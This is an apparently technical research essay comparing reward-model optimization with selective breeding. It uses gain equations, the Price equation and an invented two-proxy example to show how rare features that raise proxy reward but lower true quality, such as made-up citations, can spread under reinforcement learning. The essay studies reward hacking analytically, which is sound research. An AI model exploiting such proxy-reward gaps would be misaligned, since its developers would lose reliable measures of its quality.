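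The correlation between score and quality must be measured within prompts. A reward model might give high scores to every answer to an easy question and low scores to every answer to a hard one. Its scores would then correlate well with quality across all prompts, but they wouldn't help choose between answers to the same question. Maize breeders once had a similar problem, because plants in good soil looked like plants with good genes. In 1961, Gardner proposed dividing the field into blocks and picking the best plants within each one. Selection within blocks gained about 4% a year, while earlier selection across whole fields had achieved very little. Best-of-N likewise compares answers only within a prompt, and accuracy does too if each test comparison uses answers to a single prompt.

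### How strongly best-of-N selects

The selection intensity of best-of-N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It has no simple exact formula for general N, so people look it up. The table *Expected values of normal order statistics* gives 1.03 for N = 4 and 1.77 for N = 16, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives 2.51 for N = 100. *Note on the theory of artificial selection in finite populations* explains that breeders use the same kind of calculation when they choose from a small number of animals.

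The intensity grows very slowly after that. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* offers a short formula that works for up to 100 million draws:

$$i \approx \left(0.2069 \ln(\ln N) + 0.942\right)^4$$

For N = 60,000, roughly the number of samples that would match the 10 nats of OpenAI's reinforcement learning runs, the intensity is 4.28. This is only about 70% higher than for best-of-100, though it would take 600 times as many samples.

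### From accuracy to correlation

To use the gain equation, we need ρ, but developers usually report accuracy. If proxy and gold reward are jointly normal, the two are related by

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}, \qquad \rho = \sin\left(\pi\left(\text{accuracy} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)$$

This is a standard property of the normal distribution and has a short geometric proof. For two random outputs to the same prompt, let D be the difference between their proxy rewards and G the difference between their gold rewards, both scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The reward model ranks the pair correctly when D and G have the same sign. Since D and G also have correlation ρ, we can write G = ρD + √(1 − ρ²)·e, where e is an independent standard normal variable. The point (D, e) is then equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The lines D = 0 and G =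 0 cross at the origin at an angle of arccos ρ. D and G have opposite signs in two opposite wedges of that angle, which together cover a share arccos(ρ)/π of all directions. Accuracy is 1 minus this share, which equals the formula above.

An accuracy of 50% gives a correlation of 0, and 100% gives a correlation of 1. In between, the correlation is higher than many people would guess. At 75% accuracy, for example, ρ is 0.71.

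The formula requires accuracy against the true gold ranking, and mistakes in the test labels make a reward model look less accurate than it is. If annotators mislabel 20% of pairs at random, a reward model with a true accuracy of 75% will have a measured accuracy of 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65%. Putting 65% into the formula gives a correlation of 0.45 instead of 0.71.

### The expected gains

Take a reward model with 60% accuracy. Its correlation is sin(0.1π) = 0.31, so the expected gain from best-of-16 is 1.77 × 0.31 = 0.55 standard deviations of gold reward. With 75% accuracy, the gain is 1.77 × 0.71 = 1.25. In terms of the policy's own outputs, the first gain moves the average answer to about the 71st percentile and the second to about the 89th. The same calculation gives the other entries in this table:

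| Accuracy | Correlation | Best-of-4 | Best-of-16 | Best-of-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.61 | 1.04 | 1.47 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 0.73 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 1.43 | 2.03 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.68 | 2.38 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.51 |

This explains why accuracy predicted best-of-16 results so well in the experiments by Malik and colleagues. All 113 reward models chose from outputs of the same policy, with the same N, so i and σ_Y were the same and only ρ differed. Since ρ always rises with accuracy, ranking the reward models by accuracy would give the same order as ranking them by gain if the assumptions held exactly.

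The gain rises more slowly as accuracy approaches 100%. Raising accuracy from 60% to 70% adds 0.49 standard deviations under best-of-16, but raising it from 90% to 100% adds only 0.09. This flattening barely lowers the Pearson correlation between accuracy and predicted gain, which would still be 0.98 for reward models spread evenly between 50% and 100% accuracy. The observed 0.87 must be lower mostly for other reasons, such as measurement error or violations of the assumptions.

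Developers can also use the equation to compare improving accuracy with drawing more samples. Raising accuracy from 75% to 80% increases the gain about as much as raising the number of samples from 16 to 29. Breeders face a similar choice. In an example from *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, a breeder can make 500 measurements and must keep 50 parents. Measuring 500 animals once allows a selection intensity of 1.75. Measuring 100 animals five times each gives better estimates, but the intensity falls to 0.79 because the breeder must keep half of the animals.

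The same reasoning shows when a reward model is better than a perfect human judge. Walsh notes that indirect selection can beat direct selection when it allows a much higher intensity. Suppose people have time to compare only four outputs per prompt, while a reward model can score 16. A perfect judge gains 1.03 standard deviations from four outputs and would gain 1.77 from 16. The reward model therefore beats the judge if its correlation is above 1.03/1.77 = 0.58, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 70%.

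### When the test outputs differ from the policy's

The conversion from accuracy to correlation assumes the test pairs are random pairs of the policy's own outputs. Benchmark pairs usually come from other models, and their quality often varies more than that of the policy's outputs.

Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus random error, and the gold reward has the same standard deviation as the error across a benchmark's answers, which come from both weak and strong models. The correlation between proxy and gold reward is then 0.71, and the accuracy is 75%. Gold reward might have only half that standard deviation across answers from a single policy, while the error stays the same size. On those answers, the correlation would be 0.45 and the accuracy 65%. Best-of-16 would raise gold reward by 0.79 of the policy's standard deviations, instead of the 1.25 predicted from the benchmark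 correlation.

Even so, the benchmark could rank reward models correctly if they all lose accuracy in the same way on the policy's outputs. This may be why the correlation in *RewardBench 2* was so high despite its mix of test answers. A benchmark score can therefore be useful for choosing a reward model even when it poorly predicts how much that model will help.

The ranking can also fail if some reward models suit the policy better than others. For example, in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, retraining a reward model on the policy's outputs made it better at choosing captions but worse on a benchmark. Plant breeders face the same problem and, according to Walsh, treat the same trait in two environments as two correlated traits. When a research station selects wheat for yield on its own fields, it selects only indirectly for yield on a poor farmer's land, so the best variety at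 the station may not be the best on the farm.

In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, accuracy on the policy's own answers predicted best-of-N gains less well than accuracy on standard test data did, although the equation implies the opposite. This may be because one policy's answers to a prompt are so close in quality that many more pairs are needed to measure accuracy precisely, but the experiment doesn't show whether that was the cause. Testing on the policy's own outputs may therefore require a much larger test set to be useful.

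### When the relationship isn't a straight line

The gain equation also assumes that each extra standard deviation of proxy reward brings the same expected improvement in gold reward. If the relationship isn't linear, the winners' average proxy reward isn't enough to predict their average gold reward. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* makes the same point about breeding, where two groups of parents with the same average can have offspring with different averages if one group contains more extreme animals.

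If two variables are jointly normal, the average of one is a linear function of the other, but joint normality is hard to confirm. Houchmandzadeh (2013), in *Response to Selection for continuous traits*, simulated a million parents whose breeding values came from two overlapping bell curves instead of one. The ratio of response to selection differential, which would be a constant h² under joint normality, changed with the selection cutoff. Measured traits can follow what looks like a single bell curve even when the breeding values don't. Likewise, a normal-looking histogram of reward-model scores does not prove that gold reward rises linearly with them.

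A bend in the relationship between proxy and gold reward matters more as N grows. For example, two reward models can both have a correlation of 0.5 with gold reward but differ in the shape of that relationship. If x is proxy reward in standard deviations from its mean, expected gold reward could be 0.5x for one model and 0.5x − 0.1(x² − 1) for the other. The second curve flattens at high scores.

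| N | Gain with a straight line | Gain with a bend |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 0.66 |

Under best-of-4, the straight line and the bent line give nearly equal gains. Under best-of-100, the straight line gives almost twice the gain of the bent one, and by N = 1,000 the bent line's gain is shrinking. An ordinary accuracy test would hardly show the difference, because only about 0.6% of random outputs score as high as the average winner of best-of-100. The drop in code quality that Frick and colleagues saw with larger numbers of answers looks like a real case of a bent line, since with a straight line and a positive correlation, more samples can never reduce the expected gold reward.

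The linear relationship also fails on tasks with right and wrong answers, because the success rate can't exceed 100%. If a policy already answers 90% of questions correctly, the standard deviation of correctness is 0.3. With a correlation of 0.5, the equation predicts that best-of-16 will raise the success rate by 1.77 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 26 percentage points, to 116%. The true gain can't exceed 10 points with any reward model. Malik and colleagues probably reached this limit with their stronger policies.

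### When selection happens more than once

Best-of-N does not change the policy, so the selection intensity, the correlation and the spread of outputs stay the same even after a million prompts. But some developers train the policy on the winners and then sample from the new policy. Training can change the spread and the correlation, so the equation with the original values applies only to the first round.

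Breeders make a similar distinction. Walsh (2016) writes in *Univariate and Multivariate Selection* that genetic variances measured before selection are usually enough to predict the results of a few generations, but have essentially no predictive power once selection has substantially changed gene frequencies. Predictive power is lost fastest in clones, which pass on all their genes unchanged. A single round of selection works at least as well on clones as on animals that reproduce sexually, but repeated selection soon uses up the variation because only mutation can replace it.

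Predictions can also fail within a few generations. In *Unidirectional response to bidirectional selection on body size II. Quantitative genetics* (2020), Le Rouzic, Renneville and colleagues selected medaka, a small Japanese fish, for six generations. They bred one line only from large fish, one only from small fish, and a control line from fish of any size. In all three lines, they bred only fish that were mature at about 75 days. They estimated the genetic correlation from unselected fish and used it to predict how each line would change.

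The large line grew less than predicted, to an average of 20.95 mm. The small line hardly differed from the control, at 19.63 mm against 19.80 mm. Since size and early maturity had a strong positive genetic correlation, the large line should also have matured earlier than the control. Instead, it matured later, and the small line matured earlier. Chance and errors in the genetic estimates weren't large enough to explain the mismatch.

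The experiment also selected on two traits at once, so repetition may not be the cause. Reviewing earlier work, Le Rouzic and colleagues conclude that the theory convincingly predicts short-term change in a single selected trait. It usually predicts at least the direction of change in correlated traits, but its record is inconsistent when selection acts on several traits together. Best-of-N with a single reward model avoids this last problem. Reinforcement learning often faces it, because a KL penalty or a limit on length can act alongside the reward in each of thousands of updates.

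## Repeated selection: how the correlation changes during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes the policy's outputs, so the correlation between proxy and gold reward can change too. At every stage, the gold reward changes at a rate equal to its current covariance with the proxy reward. Geneticists have used the same rule since the 1960s to study how selecting for one trait changes another. In both fields, the most dangerous features raise the selected trait, lower the desired one and are rare at the start.

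### Exponential reweighting

Let t = 1/β, where β is the strength of the KL penalty. The policy that best balances reward against the penalty is then

$$\pi_t(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{t\, r(y)}}{Z(t)}$$

where Z(t) makes the probabilities add up to 1. At t = 0 the policy is the one training started from. A larger t means a weaker penalty and more optimization pressure.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, note that nobody can sample from this policy directly, because Z(t) is a sum over every possible output. They approximate it with best-of-Poisson, which is best-of-N with a random number of samples. If proxy rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, best-of-Poisson's KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the ideal policy's at the same average proxy reward. So in theory, proxy reward rises with KL divergence in a similar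 way under best-of-N and KL-penalized reinforcement learning.

Multiplying every probability by e^(0.1r) ten times has the same effect as multiplying by e^r once, so under exact reweighting only the total t matters, not the number of rounds. PPO differs from best-of-16 in both pressure and number of rounds, and this result suggests that pressure matters more. Multiple rounds are still useful because they let a policy reach values of t that would require an impractical number of samples in a single round.

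If t increases slightly, the probability of each output grows in proportion to its proxy reward minus the current average. Multiplying these changes by each output's gold reward g and adding them up gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_t[g] = \mathrm{Cov}_t(g, r)$$

The subscript t means that the covariance is taken over the current policy's outputs. This covariance equals the correlation between the two rewards times their standard deviations, all under that policy. Gold reward rises while the covariance is positive and falls once it is negative. Replacing g with r shows that proxy reward rises at a rate equal to its own variance, which can't be negative. A rising proxy reward is therefore no evidence that gold reward is also rising. In Lai and colleagues' experiment, for instance, the reward kept rising while the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

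### The Price equation

George Price, an American working in London, published a general version of this rule in 1970. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it by comparing a population with its descendants. Let w be a type's fitness, meaning how much it contributes to the next generation, and z the value of some trait. The change in the trait's average is

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[w\, \Delta z]}{\bar w}$$

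The first term is the effect of selection. The second term covers every difference between parents and their own offspring, including those caused by mutation and a changed environment.

Under exponential reweighting, increasing t by a small Δt gives each output a fitness of about 1 + rΔt. An output's gold reward doesn't depend on its probability, so Δz is zero and the second term vanishes. The first term becomes Cov(r, g)Δt, which matches the rule for t. The geneticist Alan Robertson had derived the covariance term for animal breeding in 1966.

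Frank argues that the Price equation, like the analysis of variance, is useful even though it is a mathematical identity. He explains that its main limit is that it gives the exact change over one step but doesn't contain enough information to follow selection over several rounds, because each round needs a new covariance. *Predicting long-term response to selection* notes that breeders can extend their own equation to many generations only by assuming that genetic variances and covariances stay constant, an assumption that geneticists dispute. Reward-model accuracy has the same limit when a developer uses it to predict the results of reinforcement learning. It provides information about the first step, but the hundredth step depends on outputs that the accuracy test may hardly have included.

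Biologists have connected the Price equation to machine learning. *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* (2015) lists reinforcement learning among the subjects that might eventually share a common theory with natural selection. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) describes learning algorithms and natural selection with one equation. Neither paper discusses reward-model accuracy, so applying the Price equation to it is an inference.

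### Why normal distributions can't explain the gap

Suppose proxy and gold reward are jointly normal across the starting policy's outputs. Reweighting by e^(tr) then moves the whole bell curve without changing its width or the correlation. The covariance stays constant, so gold reward rises in a straight line as t increases. The KL divergence is t²σ²/2, where σ is the standard deviation of proxy reward. Eliminating t gives

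$$\text{gain in gold reward} = \rho\, \sigma_Y \sqrt{2\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

A reward model with 75% accuracy has a correlation of 0.71. It would raise gold reward by 1.4 standard deviations at a divergence of 1.84 nats, which is that of best-of-16, and by 3.2 at 10 nats. Both gains are proportional to the same correlation, so accuracy would predict the results of strong optimization just as well as those of light selection. Something other than optimization strength must therefore contribute to the difference in how well accuracy predicts gains.

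The covariance itself changes at a rate of

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathrm{Cov}_t(g, r) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[(r - \bar r)^2 (g - \bar g)\right]$$

where the bars mark current averages. For normal distributions this is always zero. It is negative if the outputs with unusually high or low scores are worse than average. An overall accuracy figure doesn't measure this quantity.

Parker (1966), in *Genetic Correlation and Response to Selection in Simulated Populations*, also found that the response of the unselected trait was fairly linear under weak selection but distinctly curved under intense selection. Upward and downward selection gave symmetrical responses only for the first few generations.

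### How selection changes a genetic correlation

Selection changes a correlation most quickly through the Bulmer effect, which Michael Bulmer described in 1971. Chosen parents vary less in the selected trait than their whole generation does, and their offspring inherit part of this reduction. The genes are all still there, but an animal with weak versions of some could be chosen only if it had strong versions of others, so weak and strong versions now tend to occur together. Reproduction reshuffles the genes and mostly removes this pattern within a few generations after selection stops.

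Training a policy to imitate the winners of best-of-4 would have the same effect. If scores are normal, the winners' scores have 49% of the original variance. If the policy copied the winners perfectly, the correlation would fall from 0.71 to 0.57 under the restriction-of-range formula, and accuracy would fall from 75% to about 69%. The Bulmer effect can only move the correlation toward zero, so it can slow gains in gold reward but can't turn them into losses. Exact exponential reweighting doesn't produce the Bulmer effect when rewards are normal.

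Selection can also use up the variation that makes two traits correlate. A gene version that improves both traits spreads whenever breeders select on either, until every animal carries it, which geneticists call fixation. The gene then no longer contributes to differences between animals, so it can't contribute to the correlation. If breeders select for both traits, gene versions that improve one but worsen the other spread more slowly, and the correlation among the remaining differences can become negative.

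The evidence for this account is mixed. *Untangling the positive genetic correlation between rainbow trout growth and survival* (Vehviläinen, Kause and colleagues, 2012) describes it as one proposed explanation for negative genetic correlations, but cites a review in which 60% of correlations between components of fitness were positive. In the paper's own data on 249,166 farmed trout, from a program that had selected for growth since 1992, growth and survival still had a mean genetic correlation of 0.17 while the fish grew to market size. The correlation was positive because trout less prone to a cataract caused by parasites grew faster and survived more often. Fixation is therefore only a tendency, and other genes or new mutations can maintain a positive correlation.

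The consequences are worse for a reward model because only the proxy reward is under selection. A feature that raises proxy reward but lowers gold reward spreads instead of lingering as a compromise between the two, and gold reward falls as a result.

How long two traits stay correlated also depends on why they are correlated. In pleiotropy, one gene affects both traits. In linkage, different genes affect them, but animals tend to inherit those genes together, often because they are close together on a chromosome. Reproduction gradually separates linked genes, so a correlation caused by linkage fades, while one caused by pleiotropy lasts as long as the gene varies.

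Pleiotropy and linkage both have rough counterparts in language models. A correct fact can raise proxy and gold reward by itself, which resembles pleiotropy. A bulleted list may get a high proxy reward only because careful answers often contain one, which resembles linkage. If training makes the policy add lists to careless answers, the list still raises the proxy reward but is no longer a sign of quality. Accuracy measured on the starting policy's outputs includes both kinds of correlation in full.

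### A correlation that starts positive and ends in a loss

Bohren, Hill and Robertson (1966), in *Some observations on asymmetrical correlated responses to selection*, used a computer to see how these causes play out over nine generations. They had noticed that real experiments often violated the simple theory, in which selecting on trait 1 should change trait 2 as much as selecting on trait 2 changes trait 1, once both are in standard units. They considered only pleiotropy, since it has the most lasting effect. Their simulated animals had four genes:

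| Gene | Effect on trait 1 | Effect on trait 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Affects trait 1 only | raises | none |
| Helps both | raises | raises |
| Trade-off | raises | lowers |
| Affects trait 2 only | none | raises |

In one run, all effects were the same size, and every gene started at a frequency of 0.5 except the trade-off gene, whose version favoring trait 1 started at 0.2. Their formulas give an initial genetic correlation of about +0.14, so the first generation of selection on trait 1 should raise trait 2. But after nine generations, trait 2 had fallen by 0.39 standard deviations. Nine generations of selection on trait 2 raised trait 1 by 0.38 standard deviations.

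The difference arises because the trade-off gene could rise in frequency from 0.2 to 1, while the gene that helped both traits could rise only from 0.5 to 1. Bohren and colleagues suggest that this may be the most common cause of asymmetrical responses in practice.

In another run, every gene started at a frequency of 0.5 and the initial correlation was zero. The gene that helped both traits had a larger effect on trait 1, and the trade-off gene had a larger effect on trait 2. Selecting on trait 1 quickly fixed the gene that helped both, while the trade-off gene was still spreading. Trait 2 ended 0.46 standard deviations lower. Selecting on trait 2 raised trait 1 by the same amount.

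Bohren and colleagues found that a gene's influence on these changes depends largely on q(1 − q)(1 − 2q), where q is its frequency. This expression is zero at 0.5 and largest in magnitude near 0.2 and 0.8. The same expression follows from the rule for t when outputs have independent features. If a feature has frequency p and adds a to proxy reward and b to gold reward, it contributes abp(1 − p) to the covariance. As t increases, that contribution changes at the rate a²bp(1 − p)(1 − 2p). A rare feature that the proxy rewards therefore contributes little to the covariance at first, but its contribution grows as it spreads.

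### Two proxies with similar correlations

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Outputs vary in 22 features, which occur independently. Ten are good features, such as correct facts, and each appears in half of outputs and adds 1 to the gold reward. Ten are harmful, such as made-up citations, and each appears in 1% of outputs and subtracts 1. The other two each appear in half of outputs and have no effect on quality.

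Proxy A adds 1 for each good feature and 1 for each harmful one. Proxy B adds 1 for each good feature and 1 for each harmless one, and it ignores the harmful ones. Across the starting policy's outputs, the correlation with gold reward is 0.92 for proxy A and 0.90 for proxy B. Proxy A also ranks about 94% of pairs correctly, against 90% for proxy B, so a developer who chose by accuracy would choose proxy A. These accuracies leave out pairs with equal gold reward and count a tied proxy score as half right.

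Under exponential reweighting, a feature that adds 1 to the proxy and starts at frequency p has frequency peᵗ/(1 − p + peᵗ) at pressure t. The rest of the example follows from this formula:

| t | A: KL (nats) | A: correlation | A: change in gold | B: KL (nats) | B: correlation | B: change in gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.77 | +2.1 | 1.3 | 0.89 | +2.3 |
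| 2 | 4.0 | 0.24 | +3.2 | 3.9 | 0.87 | +3.8 |
| 2.3 | 5.1 | 0.00 | +3.3 | 4.7 | 0.86 | +4.1 |
| 3 | 8.3 | −0.51 | +2.9 | 6.0 | 0.83 | +4.5 |
| 4.6 | 22.6 | −0.92 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 0.64 | +4.9 |
| No limit | 53 | – | −4.9 | 8.3 | – | +5.0 |

At t = 1, which is about as much pressure as best-of-8, both proxies work well. Proxy A's correlation reaches zero near t = 2.3, at about 5 nats. Its gold reward then starts to fall, and by t = 4.6 it has lost the whole gain. With unlimited pressure, every output would have all ten harmful features, and the policy would be worse than before training.

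At the same t, proxy A moves the policy further than proxy B does, so the KL divergences differ. At 10 nats, about where OpenAI's reinforcement learning runs began to lose gold reward, proxy A would still be 2.6 points above its starting level, down from a peak of 3.3. Proxy B can move the policy at most 8.3 nats. Most of the difference between 0 and +4.9 at t = 4.6 therefore comes from proxy A moving the policy further.

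Proxy B's covariance with gold reward also shrinks as the good features become nearly universal, but it never becomes negative, so gold reward levels off instead of falling. Fixation alone therefore produces a plateau, and the decline under proxy A requires features that raise proxy reward but lower gold reward.

An early check would give little warning, because the harmful features are at first so rare that they hardly affect either reward. At t = 0, proxy A's covariance with gold reward is 2.40 and is falling by only 0.10 per unit of t. By the time the harmful features appear in half of all outputs, their variance has grown about 25-fold and the variance of the good features has almost disappeared.

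*Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes the same problem in a traffic simulation. The original policy, which imitated human drivers, almost never stopped indefinitely on an on-ramp, so this behavior had little effect on the correlation. Optimizing the proxy made the behavior common, and the correlation broke down. The paper proves a lower bound on the improvement in true reward for a given correlation, and this bound weakens as the policy moves away from the original. A simple bound of this kind treats the proxy reward as the sum of a part proportional to gold reward and a part uncorrelated with it, then assumes that the uncorrelated part accounts for as much of the proxy's gain as the policy's distance from the original allows. For proxy A, which has a starting correlation of 0.92, this bound guarantees an improvement only up to about 1.8 nats, close to the divergence of best-of-16, so it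 guarantees very little about reinforcement learning.

In the example, gold reward changes direction only once. Khalaf and colleagues state that for any bounded, non-negative gold reward, the average under best-of-N changes direction at most once as N grows. This can't be true for every such gold reward. Suppose the gold reward is x − 0.8x¹⁰ + 0.5x¹⁰⁰, where x is an output's percentile on the proxy, from 0 to 1. The average gold reward is 0.59 at N = 4, falls to 0.48 at N = 40, and rises to 0.66 at N = 1,000. The average is guaranteed to change direction at most once if expected gold reward changes direction at most once as proxy reward increases. That may often be a reasonable assumption, but a developer who sees gold reward fall can't be certain that more optimization would lower it further.

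### Correlations that moved during training

Two papers from late 2026 report how correlations between rewards changed during language model training. In both, the rewards came from automatic checks instead of a reward model, and the training method used both rewards. The papers therefore show that correlations between rewards can change during training, but not how often the correlation between a reward model's scores and quality changes.

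Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained a model to write programs with equal rewards for running without errors and for passing all tests. A program can't pass without running, so the correlation depends only on how common each success is. With R as the share of programs that run and P as the share that pass, it is

$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{P(1 - R)}{R(1 - P)}}$$

The share that ran soon leveled off at 0.92 to 0.96, while the share that passed kept rising, from about 0.36 to 0.54. Hu and colleagues report that the correlation rose overall. With R fixed at 0.94, the formula gives an increase from 0.19 to 0.27. The correlation rose because the policy's outputs changed, just as a genetic correlation changes with gene frequencies. The link between running and passing stayed the same.

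Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, found a much larger change in the opposite direction. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on school mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for a correct answer in the requested format. An existing method, GDPO, standardizes the rewards and adds them with chosen weights. Their method, WAS-PO, first removes the variation that the rewards share. When the rewards are highly correlated, this can give the less important reward a negative weight.

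The table shows averages over three training runs per method. The share of correct but unformatted answers is the difference between the two reward averages.

| Method and step | Correct | Correct and formatted | Correct but unformatted | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO, step 10 | 69.1% | 67.5% | 1.6% | 0.96 |
| GDPO, step 50 | 77.5% | 77.5% | 0% | 1.00 |
| GDPO, step 500 | 86.3% | 86.3% | 0% | 1.00 |
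| WAS-PO, step 10 | 67.5% | 66.6% | 0.9% | 0.98 |
| WAS-PO, step 50 | 69.7% | 27.7% | 42.0% | 0.41 |
| WAS-PO, step 500 | 80.6% | 13.2% | 67.4% | 0.19 |

With the same model and the same two rewards, the correlation was 1.00 under one method and 0.19 under the other. The WAS-PO runs also closely resemble proxy A. At step 10, the combined score that WAS-PO optimized had a correlation of about 0.83 with the format reward, calculated from the published weights, so the covariance rule predicts that formatting will improve at first. But correct, unformatted answers had the highest combined scores. They barely affected the correlation at step 10, when they made up less than 1% of outputs, but by step 50 they made up 42%.

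The comparison isn't perfect, because WAS-PO kept updating its weights while a reward model normally stays fixed. Olaleye and colleagues also saw smaller changes when they trained the model to call software tools. The estimated correlation between correctness and format started at 0.87 and fell as low as 0.53, without a collapse.

### Where training differs from breeding

A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that makes bulleted lists more likely on one prompt usually makes them more likely on others, including prompts where the reward model doesn't reward lists. Exact exponential reweighting omits this effect because it treats each prompt separately. The effect's closest counterpart in the Price equation is the second term, which covers changes that selection within the group doesn't cause. The correlation within each prompt therefore can't fully predict the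 result of even a small update.

Ordinary gradient steps also treat rare outputs differently. If a policy had a separate adjustable number for each output, a small step would change average gold reward in proportion to

$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2 \,(g(y) - \bar g)(r(y) - \bar r)$$

The covariance contains π(y) only to the first power. Squaring π(y) gives rare outputs much less influence, so they spread more slowly than under exponential reweighting. This agrees with Shang and colleagues, who proved that mistakes about outputs a policy almost never produces have a negligible effect on training. The slower spread could delay the decline under proxy A, or prevent it in a short run. Shared weights weaken this protection because a policy can learn a harmful habit from many different outputs that each occur only once.

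A policy generates each output from scratch, so it can combine behaviors that it learned separately. In this respect it resembles a population that reshuffles its genes freely more than a population of clones, although nothing in training corresponds directly to the reshuffling. At the start of the example, an output with all ten good and all ten harmful features has a probability of about 1 in 10²³, so best-of-N would never find one in practice. Reinforcement learning could still produce one by making each feature more common on its own.

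Linkage is harder to compare between animals and policies. In animals, linked genes separate at a rate geneticists can measure, even without selection. No general law gives the rate for a policy's traits. If a policy tends to write long, careful answers, length and care can stay together until some update separates them. In the WAS-PO runs, a link between correctness and format that looked almost perfect at step 10 had mostly disappeared by step 50.

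Another difference is the KL penalty, which pulls the policy back towards its start. *Predicting long-term response to selection* describes a similar effect in breeding experiments, where natural selection is likely to oppose the breeder's choices, but a developer can choose the strength of the penalty. The penalty also gives particular protection against the spread of rare features. In the example, raising a harmful feature from 1% to 50% of outputs adds 1.6 nats of KL divergence, while raising a good one from 50% to 99% adds only 0.6. With β above 0.44, training would stop before proxy A's gold reward began to fall. That threshold depends on the scale of the scores, so it isn't comparable with the 0.05 that Malik and colleagues used.

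The covariance rule still holds despite these objections, because it follows from the mathematics of reweighting and assumes nothing about genes. We can learn from breeding the ways in which covariances change, but not how fast they change for a particular policy.

### Breeding theory in language-model research

People sometimes compare training to selective breeding in informal arguments about how language models acquire their behavior. Breeding is a closer comparison than natural selection because breeders, like developers, decide what to reward and under what conditions. Unlike breeding, gradient descent adjusts every weight in response to each example and doesn't have to wait for a useful mutation. These arguments are mostly about whether models will end up with the dispositions developers want, and they rarely use the quantitative theory.

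Hu and Tang (2026) use the breeder's equation in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. They studied systems in which a language model writes four new versions of its own instructions, scores them on a small set of test questions, and keeps the best if it beats the current version. The scores reflect luck as well as real improvement. They replace heritability with the share of variation in measured scores that reflects real differences, and the equation then gives the winner's real advantage over its rivals.

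For a single choice on fresh questions, the equation predicted the ratio of real to measured advantage well. Hu and Tang compared predicted and observed ratios in nine settings and found an average error of 0.06 with normal distributions and 0.03 with the actual distribution of effects. With only 16 questions, the winner's real advantage was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage.

The equation was less reliable once a loop reused the same questions. With 16 questions, the measured improvement from the first rewrite accepted in a loop's first round was too high by 9.1 points on average, close to the predicted 9.0. For rewrites that later replaced an already selected version, it was too high by 5.2 points, well below the predicted 9.7. Hu and Tang suggest that the current version was harder to beat because it had probably won partly by luck. Improvements also became less common. On one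 task, at least 75% of first-round rewrites improved on the original one-sentence instruction, but across all settings only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the version they would have replaced.

These loops select on noisy measurements of the right quantity, whereas a reward model can consistently give high scores for the wrong one. Adding test questions reduces the luck in a loop's scores, and it did reduce the overstatement, but it wouldn't reduce a reward model's systematic errors. If proxy A scored a million more outputs from the starting policy, its correlation with gold reward would still be 0.92, and the harmful features would spread just as quickly.

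## What long-term breeding records show

In the invented example, proxy A started with a correlation of 0.92 and still ended in a loss of gold reward. Judging by breeding records, this seldom happens in real populations. A selected trait usually keeps improving for a long time, in one case for a century. Changes in other traits are harder to predict, especially after the first few generations. But the best-known side effects, such as falling fertility in dairy cows, probably came from traits that already conflicted when selection began, rather than from a helpful correlation that turned harmful.

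KL divergence gives a rough way to compare breeding generations with reinforcement learning updates, though there is no fixed conversion between them. As before, shifting a normal distribution by k standard deviations without changing its spread takes k²/2 nats. The 10 nats that OpenAI typically reached before gold reward fell therefore correspond to a shift of about 4.5 standard deviations. This is a loose inference because selected populations rarely keep their original spread.

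### A century of selecting maize

The longest record comes from the University of Illinois. In 1896, C. G. Hopkins started four strains from an ordinary maize variety called Burr's White, selecting one each for high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein in the kernel. *From Means to QTL* (Dudley, 2007) describes the method, which hardly changed afterwards. Each year the breeders analyzed individual ears and kept about one in five as seed for the next generation.

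The strains moved far outside the original range. *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection* reports that after 100 generations, oil had gone from 4–6% to 20% in the high strain and 1% in the low one, and protein had gone from 8–12% to 32% and 4%. Trials that compared generations in the same environment put the high strains at 22.4% oil and 26.9% protein, so growing conditions affect the exact figures. In those trials, oil in the high strain had risen 17.7 percentage points, which is about 43 times the spread among the original ears, or hundreds of nats by the rough conversion above.

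The high-oil strain's average gain per generation was 0.22 percentage points over the first nine generations and still 0.16 between generations 59 and 100. But its realized heritability, the response divided by the selection differential, had dropped from 0.50 to 0.08. By the breeder's equation, the later gains required parents about 2 points above average, compared with about 0.4 for the early gains. The gains continued because oil content varied more between ears in absolute terms, which gave the breeders more extreme parents to choose from. A geneticist noticed as early as 1929 that this variation was growing in the high strains and shrinking in the low ones.

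Both low strains stopped responding by about generation 76. The low-oil strain had almost no oil left to lose, and *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* suggests that the low-protein strain had reached the minimum a seed needs to survive. These plateaus didn't mean all the genetic variation was gone. After 48 generations, the breeders had started four new strains by reversing the direction of selection. Three moved back within two generations, and the reversed low-oil strain followed later.

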